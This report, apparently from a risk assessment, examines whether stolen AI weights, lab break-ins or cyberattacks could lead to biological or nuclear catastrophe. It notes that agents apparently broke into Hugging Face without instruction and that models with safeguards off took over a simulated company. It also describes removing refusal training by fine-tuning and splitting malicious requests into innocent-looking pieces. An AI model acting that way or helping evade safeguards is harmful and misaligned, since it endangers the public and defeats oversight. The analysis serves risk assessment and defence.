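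### Escaping the developer's safeguards

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists its safeguards against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Automatic classifiers screen conversations as they happen, and Anthropic also checks for misuse afterwards. It limits who gets access, investigates suspicious users, pays people to report ways around its defences, and has a process for responding quickly to new ones. The report also lists the security of the model weights. All the other safeguards depend on users reaching the model through Anthropic, so if the weights are poorly protected, a thief can run the model without them.

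A stolen copy keeps one safeguard, the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is part of the weights. But researchers have repeatedly shown that a modest amount of further training can remove it, and whoever holds the weights is free to do that.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives some idea of the safeguards a thief would escape. It covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven categories. Anthropic says it detected and shut down efforts to misuse Claude for biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Work that could support a biological weapon can look much like ordinary research, so investigators need to see a user's questions over time to judge the purpose. If someone ran a stolen model, investigators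 would have no record of those questions and no account to ban.

In one of the report's conventional weapons cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The group hid its aims and split the work across many sessions, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group then launched a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. If the group had been running a stolen copy of Claude, Anthropic would not have known about the software or the failed launch.

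Bans have limits even when the company finds the user. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses AI models that run on its owner's computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further development but did not affect the platform.

Safeguards also fail without theft. For eleven months Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In another misuse case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but was less consistent when the hacker broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A thief therefore gains less from stealing the weights than if safeguards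 were perfect. The gain is probably largest for a long project, because someone who used the hosted model for months would give investigators many chances to notice.

### Who would steal a model, and who would use it for a weapon

The Financial Times report is mainly about state hackers, and a state that steals a model has many other uses for it, such as copying the technology for its own companies, spying and military planning. A pandemic weapon would be an odd choice for most governments because the disease could spread back to their own people. That risk may not deter every government, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned them. But the Soviet programme had thousands of trained staff, and a state with that expertise would need an AI system less than a beginner would.

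Terrorist groups and lone attackers are more likely to want mass death but also to lack the skills. RAND puts well-funded terrorist organisations in its third category of attackers, so a company that met Security Level 3 (SL3) should usually stop these groups, while a company just below SL3 might not.

A stolen model could still get from a capable thief to a dangerous user. A state might give it to an armed group it supports, or someone might steal it again from a thief with poor security. The thief, or one person working for the thief, might also publish it, after which no one could take it back. An insider at the developer could steal the model and pass it on or publish it alone. No one knows how often any of these things would happen, so anyone who estimates the probability of the whole chain has to guess at this step.

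### What the laboratory trial found

The last link is whether the model's help makes a weapon more likely to work. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Neither group received any training in laboratory technique apart from safety.

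The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The difference was well within what chance would produce.

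AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That gap just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant gap. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21.

The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

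The participants' experience helps explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells rather than only describe it. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

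The finding of "no significant difference" is good evidence against AI having a very large effect on beginners, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

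Like a thief with stolen weights, participants in the trial used models without safety classifiers. But their work was easier than a real attacker's. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified some tasks and tested each one separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project. In other respects a real group could have an advantage. Each participant worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks, while a group could divide the work, take longer and choose its most able members.

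The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. They may gain more from a model than beginners do, because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, or less, because they already know most of what it could explain.

The trial's biggest limit is that participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. They mention newer biology-specific models that make fewer errors with genetic sequences, which were one of the main difficulties in the trial. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. AI's performance in cyber tests improved greatly between mid-2025 and late 2026, so its usefulness in a laboratory may have improved too.

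### Harm that needs no laboratory

Biology is the hardest use of a stolen model because the attacker has to do physical work. Breaking into computers doesn't require this, and the public evidence on that use is far more up to date. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's simulated research company. A thief with its weights would have roughly the same system, with no developer monitoring its use.

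For this reason, a theft of model weights is more likely to lead first to more break-ins than to a pandemic. Some break-ins would do only direct damage, but others could reach a laboratory, a military supplier or another AI company with a better model. The Yemeni group's work suggests that conventional weapons also fall between the two extremes, because a model can write the guidance software but somebody still has to build the rocket and get it to fly.

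### If anyone can download a similar model

The most serious objection to worrying about theft is that open-weight models will soon make it unnecessary. AISI estimates that these models lag the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that they were about three months behind on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already extremely useful to hackers, regardless of what the leading companies withhold.

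If open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones, people can now download models about as capable as those used in the laboratory trial. Stealing a model of that capability would therefore give a beginner little extra help. Stealing today's best closed model would add only the difference between it and today's best open model, and there is no laboratory evidence about that difference.

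The objection is stronger because a developer that can copy a model through its outputs has much less reason to steal the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which can transfer much of the skill. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale, using around 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. Anthropic competes with these companies, so the claim needs some caution, but the US government also took up the issue in an advisory in September 2026. Anthropic's misuse report mentions a case that involved its most powerful class of models.

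Distillation is an imperfect substitute for stealing the weights, however. Stolen weights contain everything the original model learned, while a distilled copy learns only from the original's answers. The developer's filters should remove most of the dangerous biology from those answers, so a distilled model might reason almost as well as the original but know less about what a weapon-maker wants.

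The average lag can also mislead, because open models may catch up quickly on some skills and slowly on others. Risky Business cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with the American leaders on structured cyber tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which matters more to an intruder. Neither AISI's estimate nor Epoch's covers how well models help with practical laboratory work, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

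A thief could also steal a model that has not been released. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it has no plans to release. A thief who took such a model might gain a lead over the public before any release, and open models might take longer to catch up than if the stolen model were already on sale.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on what the thief wants to do. It could help a great deal in cyber attacks, because many organisations take months to patch their systems, and a state could run many copies of the model against them at once. A biological weapon takes longer to develop, so a group that started one with a stolen model might be able to download a better model well before it finished. Theft would still give the group an earlier start and perhaps save it some failures, but any estimate of the harm should subtract what the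 group could have done with open models anyway.

A state that wants to keep its lead may gain more from stealing the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress than from stealing weights. Stolen weights go out of date as newer models appear, but a state that also stole the techniques could use them to train its own next model. A follow-up RAND study concluded that the techniques and design knowledge are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

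## What would a break-in at a biological laboratory give an attacker?

A break-in at a biological laboratory would most likely give the attacker research data. A more ambitious intruder might place fraudulent orders with a DNA supplier, interfere with the controls that keep pathogens inside a building, or misuse a laboratory whose robots take instructions over the internet. Laboratories have lost data and working time in the publicly known attacks, none of which is known to have released a pathogen.

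Something physical would still have to happen before any of these intrusions could contribute to a pandemic, and how much depends on what the intruder gets.

| Type of intrusion | What the attacker gains | What still has to happen physically | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying research data | Unpublished findings and methods | All the laboratory work, then spreading the agent | Theft |
| Tampering with DNA orders or checks | DNA that a supplier should have refused | Making a working agent from the DNA, growing it and spreading it | Usually nothing usable, at worst a local accident |
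| Interfering with containment | A chance of releasing a pathogen that already exists | Other safeguards fail and somebody catches it | Lost work, possibly a local accident |
| Misusing an automated laboratory | Some of the skilled handling | Supplying materials, collecting the product, growing and spreading it | Theft, or an experiment that the operator stops |

### Where the idea of cyberbiosecurity comes from

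Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological work from attacks and mistakes that come through computers. Jean Peccoud, a synthetic biologist at Colorado State University who co-wrote the two 2018 papers that founded the field, told Biocompare's *Cyberbiosecurity and the Need to Protect Life Science Assets* that most biosecurity rules used to be about containing samples. Now anyone can look up a DNA sequence in a public database and turn it into a molecule, so containing samples is no longer enough.

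In the earlier paper, Peccoud and his co-authors described two main threats. Someone could sabotage the machines that biologists rely on, or use computers to create dangerous biological material. In *DNA Has Gone Digital*, an essay in Scientific American, they added ordinary mistakes, which are common when people translate between a DNA molecule and its digital record. Researchers often don't check that the sample they receive matches the sequence they expected. A laboratory that would miss an honest mistake would probably miss tampering too.

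The other founding paper, *Cyberbiosecurity* (Murch, So and colleagues, 2018), set out an initial definition of the field and extended it to the manufacture of medicines. It reported on a study of a plant that makes protein-based medicines for clinical trials, which concluded that weaknesses can exist in the production process, supply chain, computer systems and building. Some of the weaknesses were useful only to someone with direct access to the site. Murch and colleagues thought that fairly simple measures would often reduce the risk considerably.

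Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses were, because Murch and colleagues published only a top-level summary. Peccoud's essay mentions a project funded by the US Defense Department whose results are classified. The founders were also proposing a new discipline, which gave them a reason to present the problem as large and neglected. *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, an international relations article, criticises the field's "futuristic threat discourses". The criticism has some merit, since most later publications are reviews and policy papers, and few researchers have tested anything in a working laboratory.

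### Stealing research

The best-documented cases come from the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 the British, American and Canadian governments accused hackers linked to Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research, which Russia denied. That December, intruders got into a server at the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, and read documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, according to Threatpost (2021). Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said the intruders had first altered some of them in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

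*The cyber threat to research laboratories* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2024) found that foreign intelligence services had moved sophisticated hackers from other work to collect information on Western vaccines and public health measures. The centre expects state spying on laboratories to continue, mostly to help those states' own drug industries. Theft is a cheap way to get findings that would otherwise require a high-containment laboratory, and few countries have many of those.

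The centre also thinks it likely that states want to steal research on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, for defensive or offensive military use. This is the most plausible way for data theft to contribute to a biological weapon. But the thief would still have to do all the laboratory work, and the states best able to do it need the stolen research least, as with stolen weights. The thief also gains only what the victim has not published. In 2005, US government scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus using published DNA sequences.

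The centre considers it unlikely that terrorists will hack laboratories, because it knows of no group with both the skill and the intent. Its assessment uses information only up to November 2023, about three years before AI models took over AISI's simulated research company. A group may therefore need much less hacking skill now than the centre assumed, though it would still need the intent and biological expertise.

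Some intruders want to change what a laboratory reports. In 2018 Russian agents planned to compromise a Swiss laboratory that was testing samples from the poisoning in Britain of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and from alleged chemical attacks in Syria. Dutch and Swiss authorities stopped them. A successful operation of this kind would not make anyone ill, but it might help a government deny that it had used a chemical weapon. The agents planned to combine hacking with physical access to the laboratory, which fits what Murch and colleagues found about direct access.

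### The Tardigrade dispute

In November 2021 BIO-ISAC, a new non-profit that shares warnings about cyber threats to the biology industry, announced that sophisticated malware had hit two biomanufacturing sites, one in the spring and one in October. Its *Tardigrade* (2021) presents the malware as an attack on vaccine manufacturing. BIO-ISAC said the malware could change its own code to avoid detection and move through a network without outside instructions. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), it also suggested that a state intelligence service was probably responsible.

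Other security researchers soon disputed this. They examined a file that the investigators had identified as Tardigrade and concluded that it was Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a network's defences that criminals also use widely. One of them, Vitali Kremez, said the file's disguise was typical of the Conti ransomware gang, CPO Magazine reported. If he was right, the attackers may have been ordinary criminals who would have attacked any company.

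BioBright, the BIO-ISAC member company that did the technical analysis, stood by its findings. Its chief executive, Charles Fracchia, told Threatpost that the critics had relied on automated tools that gave only 50 percent confidence. He said BioBright was "maybe" 65 percent confident that the malware had developed from SmokeLoader, an older, well-known malware family. He also said that outside specialists had confirmed the findings, but did not name them.

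A figure of 65 percent is weak support for such an alarming announcement, and BioBright's business includes cybersecurity for biology companies. But the critics were arguing about one file, and even if they identified it correctly, the intrusions at the two sites probably happened. It has not been proven that a state built new malware to attack vaccine makers, and Threatpost noted that there was no direct evidence that the attackers had singled out the vaccine effort. Some later writing on cyberbiosecurity still cites Tardigrade as an established case of an advanced attack.

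### Tampering with DNA orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends its sequence as a file to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Most suppliers first compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. An intruder could try to change the order on the biologist's computer or weaken the check at the supplier.

The best-known study of this is *Increased cyber-biosecurity for DNA synthesis* (2020), a peer-reviewed letter in *Nature Biotechnology* by Rami Puzis and colleagues. They disguised 50 DNA samples and screened them under the US government's guidance at the time. The screening missed 16 of them, according to Ben-Gurion University (2020), where Puzis works. They also showed how malware could alter a DNA order so that a biologist would unknowingly produce a toxin.

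The 32 percent failure rate applies to samples that experts designed to get past the check, so it is not an estimate of how many dangerous orders suppliers miss. Dark Reading's *As DNA Synthesis Evolves, Cyber-Physical Attack Worries Grow* emphasises that an attacker would also need to know a lot about the software, the screening and the biology.

The scenario is worrying because the victim does the physical work for the attacker, but the result would probably be a small amount of toxin in one laboratory, where the people at risk are the staff. A biologist seems unlikely to assemble and grow an entire contagious virus without noticing. An attacker who ordered the DNA for a virus directly would avoid that difficulty but would need the skills to use it.

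Screening has changed since 2020. In 2023 the US health department replaced the guidance that Puzis and colleagues had tested with a broader version. The new version asks suppliers to check shorter pieces of DNA and to look more carefully at their customers. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Later in 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers issued updates that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 test, so it is unclear whether current systems would catch the 16 samples.

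These changes help only where suppliers use them, and Puzis pointed out in 2020 that some companies did not screen orders at all. While that is true, an attacker has little reason to break into a careful supplier. If governments make every supplier screen, breaking into one would become more attractive, and the security of the screening software would matter more.

### Interfering with containment

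High-containment laboratories keep the air pressure lowest in the most dangerous rooms so air flows inwards. They also decontaminate their waste and handle samples inside enclosed cabinets. Operators increasingly monitor and control these systems remotely over networks, and an intruder who reached the controls could interfere with the systems.

Unlike in other types of intrusion, the pathogen already exists, so the attacker would not need to understand biology, obtain materials or grow anything, and might not even intend a release. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that ransomware could disable containment equipment directly or lock the office computers that staff use to monitor it. *Cyberbiosecurity Implications for the Laboratory of the Future* (Reed and Dunaway, 2019) also describes weak laboratory cybersecurity as a danger to workers, the surrounding community and the environment.

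The Canadian centre gives examples of attacks that led to lost work, but none that caused a containment failure. One laboratory lost a week of research data to ransomware in 2021 after a student downloaded pirated software, and it had to rebuild its systems from scratch. A US clinical laboratory lost access to its systems for almost a month in 2020 and had to do its research work on paper.

Failed ventilation alone would not be enough to start an outbreak. The samples would normally be in freezers or cabinets, the staff would be wearing protective equipment, and an alarm or a manual shutdown might work even if the network did not. To defeat all of these safeguards at once, an attacker would need detailed knowledge of that particular building. Stuxnet is a precedent for such an attack on industrial equipment, but it is widely believed to be the work of two governments.

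Accidents that involved no hacking suggest what might happen if containment did fail. In 1979 workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk left a filter off an exhaust pipe, and at least 66 people downwind died of anthrax. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread further. In 2004 SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing through infected researchers. Nine people fell ill and one died before quarantine ended the outbreak.

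A local accident is therefore the most likely result of a failure, and most failures would infect nobody. But a virus that spread more easily than SARS, or before people felt ill, could get past quarantine and cause a wider outbreak. The probability of such an outbreak is very low, and it depends mostly on which pathogens a laboratory keeps and only partly on how well it protects its network.

### Misusing a laboratory by remote control

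A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely by sending instructions as software. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that would-be weapon-makers still had difficulty getting access to laboratories, but that cloud laboratories could let them develop components without attracting attention (Defense One, *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024). A 2025 paper summarised on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page surveyed 15 cloud laboratories around the world and discussed how they could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

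That number overstates what an outsider can use, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post by a biosecurity researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the 15 are private companies' internal facilities, and only a handful sell access. One of those reportedly charges at least $250,000 a year. New customers have to set up their experiments with the provider's staff, who ask what the work is for. The laboratories are best at running thousands of similar experiments, but making a pathogen takes more varied work. The post describes contract research organisations, where people carry out experiments for clients, as a greater concern.

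The argument is persuasive about someone who poses as a customer, but less so about someone who breaks in. A hacker who took over an established customer's account would not have to pay and might avoid the first conversation about the purpose of the work. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) supports a proposal for cloud laboratories to check their customers' identities and form a security consortium like the one gene suppliers already have. Identity checks would not stop a hacker using a hijacked account, so laboratories would also need to examine the experiments, which the post recommends too. The hacker would still need the laboratory to have the right materials and would have to collect the product. An unexpected delivery address might give the operator another chance to notice the intrusion.

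Most intruders would probably want the data. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025) warns that cloud laboratories could become targets of technology theft, illicit procurement and foreign acquisition, and that some are much more aware of these risks than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about state and corporate espionage, and adds that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if people can send the same work to unregulated equipment elsewhere.

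Some technical safeguards address equipment safety rather than biosecurity. *Safe-SDL* (2026), for example, proposes safety boundaries and control mechanisms for laboratories run by AI. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the two need separate controls. A system that prevents a robot from spilling a sample would not prevent it from carrying out a dangerous experiment.

### Is the break-in ever the hard part?

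The strongest evidence that the digital step is rarely the main obstacle is that people who had information still failed. Beginners in the Hong trial rarely completed the core laboratory tasks, with or without AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but failed to produce a working biological weapon in the early 1990s. When its members sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, they used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

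Peccoud and his co-authors wrote in a 2018 essay that it would be only a slight overstatement to say that internet access is all anyone needs to create a dangerous human pathogen. Their examples don't support that. In one, a journalist ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA by post, but a fragment is far from a virus. In the other, expert scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in a specialised government laboratory.

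The case for worrying about automation is better. Software can now supply some of the skill whose scarcity protected people in the past. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on practical biology tasks, including writing the code that controls a common laboratory robot, and found that they matched or exceeded a sample of human experts. This only partly weakens an obstacle described in the Effective Altruism Forum post, that every automated laboratory has its own software to learn. The robot in the test uses a widely known programming language, but some commercial laboratories use their own.

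Writing the code is also easier than running the experiment. When OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo used GPT-5 to help direct thousands of protein-making experiments, they cut the cost by 40 percent, but engineers still had to adjust the ingredients by hand. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that automated laboratories can complete only part of the cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results on their own. It adds that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intent, and on access to tools and materials.

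Automation therefore does the most to reduce the need for careful handling. It helps less with obtaining materials, and hardly at all with spreading an agent once it is made. Puzis argued in AIChE's *Researchers Discover Flaw in Biological Cybersecurity Systems* (2021) that the threat grows as more experiments become automated, which seems right, because an intruder could remotely direct each task that comes under software control. For now, an intruder could direct few of the tasks that matter, so better hacking skills do not bring an attacker much closer to causing a pandemic.

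An attacker needs biological skills and materials to start a pandemic, but not to make an existing one worse. In October 2020 a cyberattack forced Dr. Reddy's, an Indian drug company working on Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, to close plants. The NotPetya malware had already disrupted vaccine production at Merck in 2017, and the company had to borrow doses from a US government stockpile.

The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 killed about 20,000 people a day in 2020 and 2021. If an attack on a large manufacturer had delayed its vaccine by a week, and the delay had raised deaths by one percent for a single week, about 1,400 more people would have died. The attacker would have needed no knowledge of biology. The one percent is an invented figure, and other manufacturers might have made up the shortfall. But a break-in could cause those deaths in far fewer steps than it would take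 to produce a new pathogen, and hackers have already attacked vaccine makers.

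## Could a cyberattack lead to the use of nuclear weapons?

A cyberattack could lead to nuclear use, most plausibly by frightening a government during a crisis. A nuclear-armed state that finds an intruder in its warning or command networks may think an enemy is preparing to disarm it, and may act before it learns that the intruder was only spying. An attack that cuts communications is a somewhat less likely cause. False data that convinces leaders missiles are on their way is less likely still, and a hacker sending a launch order that crews would obey is the least likely.

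No government has publicly confirmed a cyberattack on a nuclear command network, so the ranking is based on what an intruder would have to achieve in each case and on faults and accidents that had similar effects.

### From a warning to a launch decision

The United States watches for missiles with satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and radars that track missiles in flight. Both report to NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses unclassified accounts to reconstruct how warnings are handled. When one sensor system reports a possible launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to try to explain the report. If a different kind of sensor confirms it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If NORAD then has high confidence that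 an attack is under way, it calls a Missile Attack Conference and briefs the president, who decides whether to launch before the warheads arrive.

Most alarms end early. From 1977 to 1983 the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, and zero or two threat assessment conferences in each year. No American alarm is publicly known to have led to a Missile Attack Conference. Russia had something close to one in 1995, when its warning system identified a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine. Russian leaders decided not to respond.

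Leaders have very little time to decide if they want to launch before an attack destroys their ability to do so. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely decision time for a Russian leader facing missiles from American soil at 11 minutes if Russia waits for warnings from both satellites and radar, and 16 minutes if it acts on only one of them. If the missiles come from a submarine near Russia's coast, there may be no time to decide.

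Countries need less evidence in a crisis to conclude that they are under attack. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for two kinds of sensor in calm times but act on one in a crisis. They quote Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of the three were enough. If a crisis had already led intelligence officers to expect an attack, a single false sensor report could be enough to confirm it. NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, so in a nuclear crisis it would have counted the failure itself as a sign of attack.

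A cyberattack can therefore be dangerous without controlling any weapon. An intruder who switched off a radar at the wrong moment would have given NORAD one of the two signs it needed. The United States and Russia have also said publicly that they might answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy raised the possibility of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems, and Russia's published policy lists attacks on sites that its nuclear response depends on as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

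### Espionage that looks like preparation for a strike

States spy on each other constantly, and many nuclear systems share equipment with ordinary military ones. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, calls this overlap "entanglement". For example, American early-warning satellites watch for a nuclear attack but also supply data to missile defences, which an enemy would want to defeat in a conventional war.

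In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) considered what might follow if China or Russia attacked such satellites. Washington could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. It could also fear losing its chance to destroy enemy missiles before launch, which Acton calls the damage-limitation window, and be tempted to act while it still could. Acton later added a preface to clarify that he thinks an attempt to destroy the missiles would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might not understand this. An older fear is crisis instability, in which a state that expects to lose its weapons uses them, or threatens to, while it still has them.

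*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) applied this reasoning to hacking. A state could misread the purpose of an intrusion, because malware used for spying often looks like malware used for sabotage, and telling them apart takes time. Malware meant for a conventional network could accidentally spread to a nuclear one. The victim could also mistake a third country's intrusion for one by its opponent in the crisis.

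Careful analysis of the malware may not reassure the victim. Even if investigators prove within an hour that a program can only copy files, the flaw that let it in is still open, and the same intruder could use it to deliver something destructive. The victim also knows that some of its defences have failed, which it would rarely know if a spy satellite were watching it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) makes a related point about a crisis between the United States and China: most cyberattacks first need reconnaissance and preparation inside the target's network, and the network's operator often can't distinguish this from spying.

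A frightened government also has more reason to spy. In a crisis, each side wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and intercepting the other's command network traffic might reveal this better than satellites would. Even a government with purely defensive motives may therefore risk spying when discovery would do the most harm.

A government under pressure can easily blame the wrong attacker. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said the government assumed that Baghdad was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The mistake didn't lead to escalation, and the case didn't involve nuclear command. Governments now also have to consider whether AI agents chose the target themselves, since the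 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 appear to have done so without any person's instruction.

In July 2025, news organisations reported that hackers had used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software to get into the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and maintains American warheads. The Energy Department said the attack had affected very few systems, and no classified information was known to have been lost. The attack was deliberate, but it isn't evidence that hackers could launch a missile, because the agency does not send launch orders and SharePoint is office software. It does show that intruders get into peripheral networks in the nuclear weapons complex even when there is no crisis. During a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, officials might be slower to treat such an intrusion as routine.

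Acton doubts that nuclear command networks are ever completely isolated from others, though people who think the danger is small often cite their separation. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the two kinds of network have to connect somewhere. The United States does not try to separate some of its communications and warning systems. Russian experts have differed on the danger. Acton quotes three, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who wrote that their country's strategic command systems are isolated and "in all probability, not vulnerable to cyber attacks", though they thought the radio links to warning satellites were more exposed. At about the same time, another influential Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous non-nuclear threat to nuclear forces.

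Isolating nuclear systems from outside networks also doesn't stop a government from suspecting a cyberattack without evidence. If it believes its enemy could hide malware perfectly, it may blame hackers when an old component fails. Operators might prefer that explanation to admitting their own mistake.

In Acton's account, even a state badly frightened by the discovery of a spy would more probably threaten nuclear use, or move its mobile missiles out of their bases, than launch all its nuclear weapons. The United States is confident that its submarines would survive a first strike, so it has less reason to panic than China, Russia, Pakistan or North Korea. According to Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, the three Russian experts nevertheless thought that politicians and officers underestimate the danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

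Acton proposes two modest remedies. Heads of government should personally approve any intrusion into another country's nuclear systems, and rivals could promise each other not to attempt one. Nobody could verify such a promise in the usual way, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and retaliation in kind. He points to the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial hacking, after which American officials reported that such hacking had declined but not stopped.

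### Lost communications

On 23 October 2010, controllers at an air force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The air force found that the cause was an improperly installed circuit card, and said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. The fault had much the same effect as a successful cyberattack would have had, and for a while the crews could not have known whether it was a fault or an attack.

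Leaders who lose contact with some of their nuclear forces may fear losing contact with the rest and feel they must use their weapons while they still can. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) were concerned that states could lose confidence in their nuclear systems. According to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*, they thought cyber risks raised significant doubts about whether states could launch, prevent an accidental launch or pass on information in a crisis. Cimbala (2018) warns in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* that cyberattacks could also cut communication between opposing governments or confuse each side's view of events.

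Redundancy is the best answer to this danger. All nuclear states probably have several ways to pass an order. The backup aircraft in Wyoming is one example. Acton thinks a "kill switch" to permanently disable an enemy's command system is fanciful. At best an attacker could have a "pause button", and the pause would be longer for some forces than others. But redundancy protects the ability to retaliate only if leaders trust it, and American reviews have repeatedly found weaknesses. An official audit in 2015 concluded that known gaps remained.

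Some precautions against a loss of communications would increase the risk of nuclear war. A government that fears hackers might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its weapons, or let field commanders launch if they lose touch with the capital. A local communications fault could then start a war. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied American nuclear planning around 1960, found that officers were inclined to treat a communications blackout as an attack. The United States no longer delegates launch authority in this way, and modern communications rarely fail completely.

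Lost communications rank below espionage because an attacker has to break something, and redundancy works against that. Espionage needs only to be discovered.

### False warnings

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off and missile crews went on higher alert before officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Someone had loaded a training tape into the live system. On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. The false alarm recurred three days later. A failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, had garbled the data.

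No enemy was involved in any of these alarms. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that we must assume anything that can happen by mistake could, at least technically, be done on purpose. They add that an attacker would need detailed intelligence, careful planning and luck in avoiding detection. NORAD's errors in 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers that passed on warnings, while the sensors themselves showed no attack, so a telephone call was enough to expose them. To keep a false alarm going after such a call, an intruder would have to corrupt both satellites and radars, or deceive the people answering the phone.

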